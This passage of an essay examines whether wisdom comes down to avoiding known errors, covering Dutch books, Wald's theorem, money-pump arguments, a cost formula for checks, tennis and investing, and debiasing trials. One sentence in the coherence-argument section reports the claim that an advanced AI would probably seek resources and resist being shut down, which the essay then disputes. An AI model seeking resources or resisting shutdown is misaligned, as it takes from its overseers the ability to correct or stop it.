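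A person who considers only the worst case will believe, of each of the nine boxes, that it does not contain the ring. She knows that one of them does, so the most cautious person in the example knows that one of her beliefs is false. Pettigrew also lets people give some weight to the best case. Someone who gives it more than three-quarters of the weight will pick a box and believe that the ring is in it, which is the sort of leap beyond the evidence that James wanted to defend. Someone who gives it between a quarter and three-quarters will keep an open mind about one box.

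### A bet that loses in any weather

Most beliefs come in degrees, and dominance can expose errors in those too. Suppose a man is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. He will think 0.60 is a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays 1 if it stays dry. If he buys both for 1.20, exactly one will pay, so he will lose 0.20 whatever the weather and would have done better to keep his money.

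Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. If the man were 40% confident of each, a bookmaker could buy the two bets from him for 0.80 and collect 1 the next day. He is safe from both tricks only if his two degrees of confidence add up to 1. The philosopher Elliott Thornley states the general result in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), a post about AI and rational choice. Someone can lead a person into a guaranteed loss of this kind if and only if her degrees of belief break the laws of probability. People who change their minds in response to evidence in any way other than the one probability theory prescribes are also open to a guaranteed loss.

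The error remains even without bets, which matters because few people ever meet a bookmaker who knows their degrees of belief, and anyone who does can decline to bet. Pettigrew describes an argument by the philosopher Jim Joyce that judges degrees of belief by their accuracy instead of by the money they lose. A common measure of inaccuracy squares the gap between each degree of belief and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adds up the results. The man who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If he had been 50% confident of each claim, he would have scored 0.50 either way. Lower scores are better, so he could have been closer to the truth in both cases, and he could have worked this out without knowing the weather.

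The argument depends on how we measure error. Pettigrew points out that under a square-root rule, a person who gives both claims a probability of 0 is not dominated. The square roots of her gaps add up to 1 whatever the weather, while those for the sensible-looking 50% and 50% add up to about 1.41. Most writers on the subject would count this against the square-root rule, but they then need a reason to prefer one measure of error to another.

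### Wald's result

The Dutch book shows that ruling out one kind of error can impose a definite structure on what remains, since the man's two numbers must add up to 1. The statistician Abraham Wald proved a similar result about whole methods of making decisions.

A decision rule specifies what to do for each possible observation. Suppose a farmer must either harvest today or wait a week. If he waits and a storm comes, he loses 10. If he harvests and the week stays dry, he loses 4, because the grain isn't ripe. His barometer falls on 80% of the days before a storm and on 20% of the days before a dry week. He can choose among four decision rules.

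| Rule | Average loss if a storm comes | Average loss if it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always harvest | 0 | 4 |
| Always wait | 10 | 0 |
| Harvest only if the barometer falls | 2 | 0.8 |
| Harvest only if it doesn't fall | 8 | 3.2 |

The last rule is worse than the third whether or not the storm comes, so he can discard it without any idea of how likely storms are. He can also discard tossing a coin, which might have seemed reasonable. On average it loses 5 in a storm and 2 in a dry week, and the third rule does better in both.

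Each of the three remaining rules is best for some range of storm probabilities, and the discarded rules are never best. If a storm is less than about 9% likely, he should always wait. Between about 9% and 62%, he should follow the barometer, and above 62% he should always harvest.

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that this holds well beyond farming. A rule is a *Bayes solution* if it gives the lowest expected loss under some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances. Under some weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes solution, there is a Bayes solution that does at least as well whatever the circumstances. When there are only finitely many possible circumstances, observations and actions, and people may choose between rules at random, the undominated rules are exactly those that minimise expected loss under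 some assignment that gives every circumstance a probability above zero.

This is the best formal case for the idea that removing mistakes can by itself lead to something positive. The farmer only threw out rules that were worse in every circumstance, and he was left with rules that weigh risks by their probability. He didn't start with a view about the weather or a theory of how to weigh risks. If all wisdom worked like this, a person could become wise just by discarding bad ways of deciding.

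But before he could start, he had to know that a ruined crop is two and a half times as bad as an unripe one, that storms were the danger, and that his choices were to harvest or to wait. If he could have borrowed his neighbour's barn, he wouldn't have learned that by comparing the four rules. The theorem also doesn't cover the kind of wisdom the daughter showed when she moved her mother's bed downstairs.

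Removing dominated rules also takes a lot of work outside textbook examples. If the farmer had ten instruments that each gave one of two readings, there would be 1,024 possible combinations of readings, and the number of rules for when to harvest would have 309 digits. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related argument that maximising expected value is intractable, and that people and machines with limited time can have good reason not to attempt it. Wald's theorem therefore gives little support to the priority claim, because it doesn't show that dominated rules are easy to find.

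### The coherent fool

A person can pass all these tests and still be a fool. Suppose a man gives odds of a million to one that his neighbour is poisoning his tomatoes. A laboratory finds no poison in them, a result a thousand times more likely if the neighbour is innocent than if he is guilty. The man revises his odds to a thousand to one, as probability theory requires, and is still 99.9% sure of the poisoning. His degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, and nobody can sell him a set of bets that is bound to lose.

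More evidence would help him, since two more such test results would bring his odds to a thousand to one that the neighbour is innocent. The formal results help a little too, because a rule that minimises loss under probabilities that give every circumstance some chance can't treat the neighbour's innocence as impossible. But the formal results don't require him to order another test before he climbs over the fence, and they are consistent with his starting at a trillion to one.

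Evidence is less help with foolish goals. A woman who wants only to own as many teaspoons as possible might sell her house to buy them and never make a trade that leaves her with fewer. None of her choices is dominated, and by her own standards she has made no mistakes, because nothing else she could have done would have brought her more teaspoons.

It can even be hard to tell whether someone has made a dominated choice without knowing what she wants. Suppose a woman pays to move from Leeds to York, then to Hull, then back to Leeds. She has paid for three moves and ended up where she started, but she hasn't wasted her money if she wanted to live for a year in each city. We can describe almost any behaviour as the efficient pursuit of some goal if we are free to choose the goal afterwards, so *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that coherence alone is not informative.

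A defender of the reduction claim can rightly say that the man with the tomatoes and the woman with the teaspoons are obviously unwise, and that removing their unwisdom would make them wiser. But explaining what is wrong with them requires a view about what counts as good evidence and a view about what is worth wanting, and dominance provides neither.

### Whether a person has to rank everything

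Wald's farmer could put a number on every outcome, but many people facing hard choices can't. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson discusses someone comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law. She may not think that either career is at least as good as the other. A dispute that began among researchers worried about advanced AI is mainly about whether she is making an error.

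The *coherence argument*, as Thornley reconstructs it, starts from the premise that there are theorems showing that any agent whose choices don't maximise expected value by some consistent measure is liable to pursue a strategy that another available strategy dominates. Another premise is that a sufficiently advanced AI system won't do that, and the conclusion is that it will act as an expected-value maximiser. Proponents often add that such a system would probably seek resources and resist being shut down. If the argument worked, avoiding this one kind of mistake would be enough to determine the whole form of an agent's preferences.

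Thornley objects that no such theorems exist, and he goes through the results that people usually cite. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximises expected value if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. One of these is *completeness*, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. But the theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only beliefs, not preferences. Wald's result concerns dominance too, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

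Completeness is a substantive requirement, even though a person who has to choose will choose something. Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference. If the student were exactly indifferent between the clarinet and the law, an extra pound on either side would decide the matter. If an extra pound makes no difference, and neither does an extra thousand, she has what he calls a *preferential gap*.

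The usual argument that gaps are irrational is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves a person worse off by her own standards. Suppose the student holds a place to study the clarinet with a bursary of £1,000. Someone offers her a law place in exchange. She doesn't prefer what she has, so she may accept. The same person then offers to swap the law place for a clarinet place without a bursary. She doesn't prefer the law place to that either, so she may accept again. She now has a clarinet place again, but has lost the £1,000.

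She *may* accept, but she could refuse either trade without acting against any of her preferences. Thornley proposes a simple policy of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. If she has given up the clarinet place with the bursary, she won't then accept the same place without it. He argues that this policy protects her from every money pump aimed at her gaps and never requires her to go against a preference. He assumes that her definite preferences are consistent with one another, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices. If she doesn't know which trades are coming, he would blame any loss on her ignorance rather than her preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen (2023) has since given a formal version of such a policy. *Absolutist AI* (2023) also says that people with gaps may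 pursue dominated strategies but don't have to.

The main opposing case is Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends money pumps for three of the four conditions, including completeness, and offers something close to one for the fourth. Completeness matters most because, by Gustafsson's own account, his arguments for the other conditions assume it. His arguments also assume that whether a choice is reasonable depends only on what the person can still reach from where she is, a principle that *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* sets out and questions. The student breaks this principle when she refuses the second trade because of what she held before the first. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) grants that nobody can exploit a person who sticks to a plan, but denies that rationality requires sticking to one, on the grounds that rationality applies to actions one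 at a time.

That may be right about what rationality requires, but the student only needs the policy to be open to her and to work. It does have a side effect: once she has swapped the clarinet place with a bursary for the law place, she has to act as if she preferred law to the clarinet place without a bursary. After enough trades, she could become hard to distinguish from someone who had ranked everything. Critics can fairly say that she is filling in the gaps in her ranking as she goes along. But how she fills them depends on what she happened to be offered first, and a different order of offers could have produced a different ranking.

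Some of the replies to Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* were about its title. One commenter offered a short theorem showing that an agent who can't be money-pumped has no circular preferences, and complained that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that an agent can avoid circular preferences without maximising anything. By the end they agreed that the conclusion follows if preferences are complete and transitive (meaning that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C). They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had only left an assumption unstated. Another commenter thought that Thornley needed a much stronger case against completeness.

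A later reply, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024), gives a small proof for a world in which each state and action together determine the next state, and only the state at some final time has value. This makes errors much easier to identify. The woman who moved from Leeds to York to Hull and back could not defend her moves in such a world, because a year in York would be worth nothing in itself. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) had already defended a more modest conclusion, that these arguments show a pressure towards pursuing goals consistently. This is compatible with Thornley's objection, and it seems to be about as much as the arguments can support.

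Even if gaps don't expose people to money pumps, they may cause another problem. Suppose a boy can have an apple and an orange. He has no preference between that pair and two apples, or between that pair and two oranges, and an extra penny wouldn't give him one. He can take the apple and the orange, or toss a coin for either two apples and a penny or two oranges and a penny. On average the toss gives him an apple, an orange and a penny, so if he goes by averages he should prefer it. But however the coin lands, he will get something he doesn't prefer to the apple and the orange he gave up.

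*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that the difficulty is general. A person whose preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both of two principles. Under Independence, a person who prefers one thing to another should still prefer it when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead. Under Negative Dominance, nobody should prefer one gamble to another unless some prize in the first is better than some prize in the second. Breaking either principle looks like a plain mistake, so he can't decide which one to give up just by resolving to avoid errors.

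## When removing known errors is the cheapest improvement

The priority claim is about effort, so it doesn't depend on whether a person's preferences have gaps. It takes effort to describe an error, look for it in the decision at hand, notice it if it is there, and correct it.

Suppose a builder sometimes agrees to a fixed price before anyone has tested the ground, and loses a lot of money when the foundations have to go deeper than planned. He starts paying a retired colleague to read each contract before he signs it.

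| Symbol | Meaning | The builder's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *q* | How often he makes the error | 5% of contracts |
| *d* | Share of the errors that she detects | 60% |
| *r* | Share of the detected errors that he corrects | 50% |
| *L* | Loss avoided by correcting one | £100,000 |
| *c* | Cost of the check | £200 |
| *a* | Share of sound contracts on which she raises a false alarm | 10% |
| *m* | Cost of a false alarm, mostly in delay | £2,000 |

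On average, the check is worth this much per contract:

*q·d·r·L* − *c* − (1 − *q*)·*a·m*

The check saves him an average of £1,500 per contract. Her fee takes £200 of that and false alarms take £190, so he gains £1,110. A more careful builder, who makes the mistake in only one contract in 200, saves £150, but the fee and false alarms cost him £399, so he loses £249 per contract. With these figures, the check is worth having for anyone who makes the mistake in more than about one contract in 75.

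The formula also shows why an error can be well known and still not worth checking for. Suppose the first builder badly wants the work and acts on only a tenth of his colleague's warnings. She still detects most of his errors, but he now loses £90 per contract by employing her. If he acted on all her warnings, he would gain £2,610. That would help him more than finding a sharper colleague, since even one who missed nothing would gain him only £2,110 if he ignored half of her warnings.

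He has some reason to ignore her. She raises a correct alarm on 3% of his contracts and a false one on 9.5%, so about three in four of her warnings are wrong. For the careful builder, 97% would be wrong. People have less reason to believe warnings about rarer errors, so *r* will probably fall as *q* falls.

The formula leaves out the cost of identifying the error. If the builder had to lose £50,000 on a job before he understood what he was doing wrong, he would need 46 contracts to earn it back. But other builders have made this mistake for centuries, and he can learn about it from them for free. This is the main reason the priority claim is about *known* errors.

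A positive result shows only that a check is worth having. The claim that it should come first is stronger, because the check must then be better than anything else the builder could do with the same time and money. If he could spend the £200 looking for better jobs, with a one in ten chance of finding one that pays £20,000 more, he would gain £1,800 on average after subtracting the £200. He should then do that first, and have the contract checked as well if he can afford both.

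### Why checks are often cheap

Recognising a fault is often easier than specifying what would be excellent. A teacher can find a missing verb in an essay within seconds but still be unable to explain what would make the essay good. One serious fault can also be enough to reject a plan, so no number of good features is enough to approve it. A mechanic who finds that the brakes have failed can tell the owner not to drive without checking the tyres. Looking for faults helps much less with errors of omission, because they leave nothing to point to.

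The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought that people underrate knowledge of what not to do. In *Negative Expertise*, Minsky (1994) compared people to an animal already fairly well adapted to its surroundings. Most mutations harm such an animal because "near the top of any hill, most steps go down". Similarly, if a family's weeks already run fairly well, most ways of rearranging their lives would make things worse, so someone who can reject bad ideas is more useful to them than someone who has many new ones.

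The argument is weaker for people who aren't already doing fairly well. A man who is drinking himself out of a job could improve his life with almost any change. The argument also leaves out changes that make life worse before they make it better. A family might be far happier in another town, but they will never find out if they aren't willing to go through a miserable first year there.

Minsky also thought that knowing what to avoid can save effort when deciding. Someone leaving a room doesn't have to reject the idea of jumping out of the window, because it never occurs to her. Ruling out bad options in advance takes less time than considering and rejecting them. When avoiding an error has become this habitual, *c* is close to zero.

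But forming the habit of avoiding an error may take a lot of effort, even if avoiding it afterwards takes almost none. This is partly because it is hard to learn from an expert what she avoids. Minsky pointed out that knowledge of what not to do never appears in behaviour. An apprentice could watch a master carpenter for a year without seeing the cuts she doesn't make. Minsky also believed that much of this self-censorship is unconscious, so the carpenter may not be able to tell him about them either.

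### Tennis and the stock market

Checking for known errors helps most where mistakes cause most of the bad results. The scientist Simon Ramo argued that ordinary tennis is like this. He wrote a book of advice for players who, like him, would never be very good. According to Sports Illustrated's *If you must be mediocre at tennis* (1970), he thought professionals and ordinary players play different games that need different strategies. For the ordinary game he recommended a serve he called the "micro-cannonball", which isn't particularly fast but tends to land in the box.

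Ramo also noticed that one mistake can lead to others. In *Simon Ramo's Guide to Playing 'Smart Up' Tennis* (Los Angeles Times), he describes a player who sprints across the court for a ball he should have let go. The player arrives out of breath and fumbles the next two or three easy returns, when conceding the first point would have lost him only that one.

Morningstar's *Whoever makes the fewest mistakes wins* summarises the contrast as professionals winning points and amateurs losing them. The figures usually credited to Ramo are that players win about 80% of the points in professional tennis and lose about 80% in amateur tennis. The professional figure doesn't fit modern records. Tennis Abstract's *Winners, Errors, and Misinformation* (2016) analysed nearly 1,500 professional matches, leaving out aces, double faults and the returns that a good serve forces a player to miss. Unforced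 errors ended 46% of the men's rallies and 49% of the women's. Winning shots ended about a third, and the rest ended when a player missed a difficult ball. Leaving out serves raises the share of unforced errors, but even with serves included, they ended about a third of the men's points at the 2015 French Open and US Open. The gap between professional and amateur tennis is therefore probably smaller than Ramo's figures suggest.

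A small reduction in those mistakes could make a large difference. Peiris, Epasinghege Dona and Swartz (2024), in *Analysis of the Impact of Unforced Errors in Tennis*, simulated matches between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal by drawing points at random from 35 of their real matches. They then cancelled a tenth of Federer's unforced errors, and for each one gave him a 53% to 60% chance of winning the point, depending on how long the rally had lasted. His share of points rose only from 49.5% to 50.3%, but his share of simulated matches rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, because a small advantage on each point adds up over the hundreds of points in a match.

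This estimate of the benefit assumes no downside, because the simulated Federer makes fewer errors while hitting every other shot exactly as before. A real player would probably have to aim further inside the lines, which would give Nadal easier balls to attack. The same match records suggest that this trade-off is real. Mats Wilander, a great champion, had the lowest error rate among the men, but Petra Kvitova, who won Wimbledon twice, had one of the highest among the women. She presumably could have made fewer mistakes by hitting less hard, but it isn't obvious that she would have won more.

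The investment consultant Charles Ellis applied Ramo's idea to fund managers in 1975. In *The Loser's Game*, reprinted in 1995, Ellis argued that professional money management had become a game that one wins "by avoiding mistakes rather than by positive achievement". Ramo thought ordinary tennis was a loser's game because the players are bad, whereas Ellis thought investing had become one because so many of the players were good. Pireu (2021), in *The winner is the person who makes the fewest mistakes*, quotes Ellis as saying that games won by brilliance "tend to self-destruct" because they attract too many people who want to win. When a fund manager buys a share because she thinks it is cheap, the seller is often another well-informed professional who thinks it isn't. She can't be sure that her judgment is better than the seller's, and she pays trading costs either way.

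Avoiding mistakes is likely to be the best use of effort in two situations. In Ramo's, people make so many gross errors that almost any check will catch some. In Ellis's, people may make few gross errors, but they have little to gain from anything else they could try. The second situation supports the priority claim only where competition has used up the opportunities, and most personal decisions aren't like that. For example, a man who wants to get on better with his sister may still have useful things to try, because no one is competing with him for them.

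### Mistakes that end the game

Some mistakes prevent a person from making any more decisions of the same kind. A restaurant with a 5% chance of going bankrupt each year has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years (0.95 to the 20th power). If the owner can reduce the yearly chance to 1%, the chance of lasting 20 years rises to 82%. In any single year, the difference is only four percentage points, and she might think it too small to bother with.

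Avoiding ruin also protects everything else she achieves. Suppose the restaurant's value grows by 10% in each year it survives. Reducing the annual risk of bankruptcy from 5% to 1% would raise its average value after 20 years as much as increasing its growth to about 14.6% a year with the risk still at 5%. If her main risk is an unpaid insurance bill, she can reduce it in an afternoon, whereas few restaurant owners know how to increase growth that much.

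The risk of ruin can therefore make rare errors worth checking for. The careful builder lost £249 on each check because he made his mistake in only one contract in 200. If that mistake would also destroy his business, worth another £900,000, *L* rises to £1 million and he gains £1,101 per contract. Minsky made this point more generally when he wrote that, in a world with more perils than opportunities, a creature's first goal has to be not to get killed.

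The investor Charlie Munger, Warren Buffett's business partner for decades, gave similar advice. He said that he and his colleagues had gained a remarkable long-term advantage by trying to be consistently not stupid, instead of trying to be very intelligent. This is useful as a successful investor's view of his own career, but it isn't evidence that the policy works. Other investors may have tried just as hard and had ordinary results, but they are less likely to be quoted. Munger was also extremely clever, so he couldn't easily tell how well he would have done by avoiding stupidity alone.

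### When a few successes matter most

Munger also said that his company would have had a fairly average record without its fifteen best decisions. If so, he had to survive long enough to make those decisions and then make them. In fields like investing, where a few large successes bring most of the returns, a check that prevents many errors can do more harm than good if it also blocks one of those successes.

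Suppose a publisher has a hundred first novels on her desk. Ninety-nine would lose £10,000 each, and one would earn £5 million. If she publishes them all, she makes £4.01 million. Her assistant offers to read them first, for free. He can spot 90% of the failures, but the profitable novel is so odd that he has a 50% chance of rejecting it too. On average, he would prevent about 89 of the 99 mistakes and cut her losses on bad books to £99,000. But her average profit would fall by £1.6 million, to about £2.4 million, because *m*, the cost of a false alarm, is the £5 million the good novel would have earned.

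The psychologist Gary Klein makes a broader argument against concentrating on errors in *Seeing What Others Don't* (2013). He draws performance as two arrows, one pointing down for errors to reduce and one pointing up for insights to increase. He argues that eliminating every error would still not create any insights. In one of his examples, a young policeman stuck in traffic behind a new BMW sees the driver flick cigarette ash onto the upholstery. He concludes that the car is stolen, because neither an owner nor a friend who had borrowed it would do that, and he is right. If he had noticed nothing, no supervisor could have found a mistake in what he did.

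Klein also suspects that reducing errors conflicts with gaining insights. An analyst who has to document every source and attach a probability to every assumption has less time to work out what is going on, and learns to distrust any idea that she can't yet prove. According to Klein, an experienced intelligence analyst said that each of his own successes had involved breaking some rule of good practice.

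These stories are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 120 insights Klein collected are mostly cases in which somebody turned out to be right. A policeman who stops every driver with odd habits will also stop many people who are merely untidy, and those stops would not appear in a collection of insights. The analyst whose successes all involved breaking the rules may have broken them in some of his failures too. To compare insight with error reduction, we would need to know how often people's hunches are wrong and how much harm the wrong ones do.

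Klein thinks that managers prefer reducing errors because it is often easier and because mistakes are "visible, costly, and embarrassing". This suggests a problem with the priority claim, regardless of how common good hunches are. A bank's accounts show the loss from a bad loan, but not the profit it missed by turning down someone who would have built a great company. If managers count the losses that a check prevents but never see the opportunities that it removes, they will underestimate the downside of error reduction. The formula includes that downside, but someone still has to estimate *a* and *m*, and those are the figures that organisations are least likely to have.

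### Too many checks, and opposite errors

A good check leaves fewer errors for the next one to catch, so each additional check is worth less. Suppose the first builder keeps hiring readers as good as his colleague, each of whom finds and corrects 30% of the remaining errors. The second reader is worth £657 per contract, the third £340 and the fourth £118, while the fifth loses him £37. These figures overstate the value of the later readers if the errors the first one missed are harder to find, or if a builder who has ignored one warning is less likely than others to heed the next, so in practice he should probably stop sooner.

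An American intelligence official explained the same problem to Klein using passwords as an example. Eight characters are safer than four, and sixteen are safer than eight, but a hundred are far more trouble than they are worth. Extra reviews can also remove what was valuable. Several months before the Berlin Wall fell, a CIA analyst drafted a paper explaining that the obstacles to German reunification were fading. His colleagues added caveats and counterarguments, each of which might have made the paper slightly safer, until a reader could barely find the original point.

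A check that has stopped finding errors may still be worth keeping, because its value depends on how often people would make the error without it. A nurse may be more careful knowing that a colleague will count the instruments after an operation, and if the hospital stopped the count, *q* might go back up. The check's record alone doesn't show whether it is useless or working very well.

Correcting one error can also produce the opposite error. A woman who has lent money to too many unreliable friends may start to suspect everyone and refuse the one friend who would have repaid her. The formula includes the check's false alarms but leaves out changes in people's behaviour when the check raises no alarm. Suppose the builder becomes so nervous about fixed prices that he walks away from 2% of his contracts, all of them sound and each worth £60,000 to him. He then loses an average of £1,200 per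 contract, more than the £1,110 he was gaining.

Klein finds this pattern in organisations, where fear of saying something wrong leads people to say too little. After critics attacked the BBC for broadcasting false stories about Iraqi weapons, it introduced stricter reviews, and by 2012 its editorial guidelines ran to 215 pages. It then made the opposite error, cancelling a report that Jimmy Savile, a popular television presenter who had recently died, had molested children, and broadcasting tributes to him instead. Soon afterwards it repeated the original error by running a false story that accused a former politician of child abuse, apparently without checking whether the accuser was credible. Klein blames staff who cared more about filling in forms than asking the right questions. But he also says the most experienced people were away or had lost their jobs, which could explain both failures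 without the guidelines.

Trusting people too much and trusting them too little both do harm, so a person who corrects one has to judge how far to go, and she can't settle that from a list of mistakes. Other errors, such as forgetting to lock the back door, have no serious opposite, since overcorrecting only means checking it twice. The same is true of skipping a survey or bidding past a limit written down that morning. The claim that avoiding known errors should come first is most convincing for errors like these, where more care is nearly always better and takes little time.

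### Errors that nobody has listed

Nobody can look for an error that no one has described. This matters little to a builder, because builders have had centuries to find the mistakes in their trade, but much more to someone facing a situation that is new to everyone.

A list of known errors can also go out of date, so David Manley's warning against following inherited practices without reflection applies to it. In the same comments, published by AI Impacts, he describes people who wisely follow an old method of making arrows because they know that many generations have improved it and that they are unlikely to do better from scratch. A list of errors is likewise safest when its user knows why each item is there. For example, "Never buy a house without seeing it" is good advice because photographs can hide damp, and someone who knows this can tell when a trusted surveyor's visit would do instead.

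In his 2024 entry to the AI Impacts competition, Rudolf Laine identified wrong paradigms as a kind of strategic error that is especially hard to remove. A *paradigm* here is the framework of assumptions within which people pose their questions. According to AI Impacts' summary, he thinks wrong paradigms seem hard to solve with AI, even though AI could help people simulate the results of their plans. The difficulty is much older than AI. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth found that their predictions were slightly off, and they added small extra circles, called epicycles, to correct them. Removing these known errors improved their predictions but would never have revealed their most important mistake, which was placing the Earth at the centre.

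Laine adds that making corrections easier could make a wrong paradigm last longer. Someone who has to calculate each new epicycle by hand may eventually get annoyed enough to look for a better theory. If a machine adds the epicycles in the background, people lose that reason to look. The same can happen in a marriage, where a couple who are unhappy because they want different lives might become very good at settling quarrels about the washing-up, and so take years longer to notice what is wrong.

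A defender of the priority claim can reply that some checks don't require anyone to know the error in advance. The father who took a job in another city could have caught his mistake by remembering why he took it, without a list that had "renting a room near work" on it. Minsky proposed that a mind could make such checks in general if one part, the B-brain, watched another part, the A-brain, which deals with the world. If A keeps repeating itself, B makes it try something else, and if A is making no progress towards its goal, B makes it review the goal. B doesn't need to understand A's work, just as a consultant doesn't need to know how to make a firm's products to notice that its meetings never end in a decision.

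In *Potentially useful projects*, Leong suggests a similar tool, a "decision sanity-checker", in which a language model would try to catch egregiously bad decisions before people finalise them. He argues that avoiding even one such decision could bring enormous benefits, meaning *L* would be very large. But a tool that looks for anything egregious, instead of one familiar mistake, will probably raise more false alarms, and people about to make a terrible decision may be the least willing to listen.

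An experiment by Klein, David Snowden and their colleagues suggests where a general check might help most. They gave seven teams of four military or intelligence officers a scenario that seemed to mean one thing while small clues, which grew stronger over time, pointed to another. None of the teams worked out what was going on. But each officer kept a private diary, and in every team at least one officer wrote down some of the clues. The officers rarely mentioned these clues to their leaders, who ignored the few they heard about. A leader who asked every hour whether anyone had noticed something that didn't fit would have had a good chance of hearing about the clues. The question takes a minute and requires no list of errors. The researchers didn't test it, though, and leaders who ignored the clues they heard might also have ignored the answers.

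The priority claim therefore also covers some errors that nobody has listed, because general checks can catch them. These are mainly errors that leave signs while people are still thinking, such as repeating the same steps or finding an observation that nobody can explain. General checks are less likely to catch a mistake that feels like progress. Minsky's B-brain might have noticed that an astronomer was getting lost in detail and made him take a broader view, but the astronomer would still have had to think of putting the Sun in the middle.

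## Trials of training, checklists and other ways to avoid known errors

The figure of 60% for the mistakes the builder's colleague caught was invented for the example. Experiments can measure how many errors a real check removes and whether people decide better as a result.

### One session of training

*Debiasing* means training or procedures meant to reduce systematic errors of judgement. Early attempts were discouraging because people often learned to avoid an error on the kind of problem they had practised, then made it again on a different kind. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single training session could do better. An American intelligence research agency paid for the work and chose six biases that affect its analysts. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the fundamental attribution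 error (blaming someone's character for what their situation made them do) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others). The second covered anchoring on the first number one hears, assuming that other people think as one does, and judging how likely something is by how typical it looks.

In two experiments, the researchers recruited people in Pittsburgh and randomly gave each person either a half-hour video or a computer game lasting about an hour. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour. After each level, he gets an explanation of the biases, feedback on how biased his decisions were, and practice problems. Participants took a test of bias before the training, another straight after it, and a third online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second. In the first experiment, 243 people finished the laboratory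 session and 196 finished the later test. In the second, 238 finished the session and 192 the later test.

The first game cut bias scores by 46% immediately and by 35% after eight weeks. The second cut them by 32% immediately and by 24% after twelve weeks. At the later tests, the reductions from the videos were about 20% and 19%. Psychologists often express such changes as *d*, the size of the change in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For the first game, *d* was 1.68 immediately and 1.11 after eight weeks.

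These effects are large, but Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from having taken a similar test before. The comparison between the game and the video doesn't have this problem, because both groups took the same tests. The game did better overall in both experiments, though in the second, the difference at twelve weeks was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Several of the researchers had helped make the games, although outside analysts checked their figures.

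The video was better at teaching people about the biases. Immediately after training in the first experiment, people who had watched it scored 69 out of 100 on recognising biases and telling them apart, while people who had played the game scored 59. Yet the players were less biased, so being able to recognise a bias is evidently not enough to avoid it. The feedback and practice in the game may have made the difference.

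The first experiment also tested whether the training carried over to unfamiliar problems. The game taught three standard tasks that reveal confirmation bias, and the researchers tested players on six. Players became less biased on both the taught and the untaught tasks. They did somewhat better on the taught ones immediately afterwards, but after eight weeks there was no clear difference, so they hadn't just memorised the answers. But they still knew that they were taking a test of bias, and people rarely get that sort of warning before a real decision, such as buying a house.

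### A test that nobody announced

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed the warning. They offered the missing-neighbour game to business students at HEC Paris as free training in managerial decisions. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes. Different staff ran the game and the case, the syllabus didn't mention the case, and nobody told the students that the two were connected. The 182 students who happened to play the game before the case formed the trained group, and the 108 who were due to play it afterwards formed the untrained group.

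In the case, which is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, each student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day or withdraw at a known cost. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed, and has no clear pattern by itself. A second graph, on a different scale, shows the races without a failure. Comparing the two shows that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold, but a student already inclined to race may look only at the first.

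Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained students. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the publisher's website gives this 19%, but another copy of the article says 29%, which doesn't fit its own percentages. The effect is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from an 8% to a 67% reduction in the odds of racing, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to about 26 percentage points.

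The main weakness is that the students chose their own training sessions. Those who signed up early may already have been better at making decisions, and the trained group did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect remained after they adjusted for those scores, grades and work experience. It also remained among the 50 students who played the training game within a day before or after the case, who should have been more alike. Of these, 50% of those who played before the case chose to race, compared with 86% of those who played after. Both checks help, but neither is as good as assigning students at random. The researchers also had not published their analysis plan in advance.

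Some evidence suggests that the training's effect lasted. Of the students who had played six or seven weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, compared with 57% of those who had played within the previous 11 days. Chance could explain that difference. But the earlier group had only 57 students, so the study could easily have missed some fading.

In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not clearly more arguments against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature. So the training seems to have led them to drop some bad reasons without finding many new good ones, and that was enough to change some of their decisions. We would expect this if the priority claim is right, though the students may have made up their reasons after deciding.

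The training might also have made students more cautious in general. Trained students were less confident in their answers, and withdrawing was the cautious choice. Sellier and colleagues argue against this explanation because a student's confidence did not account for the effect of training, but someone can be more cautious without reporting less confidence. A second case, in which withdrawing was still the cautious choice but racing was the right one, would have shown whether the training made students too cautious.

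Most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

### What the other trials add

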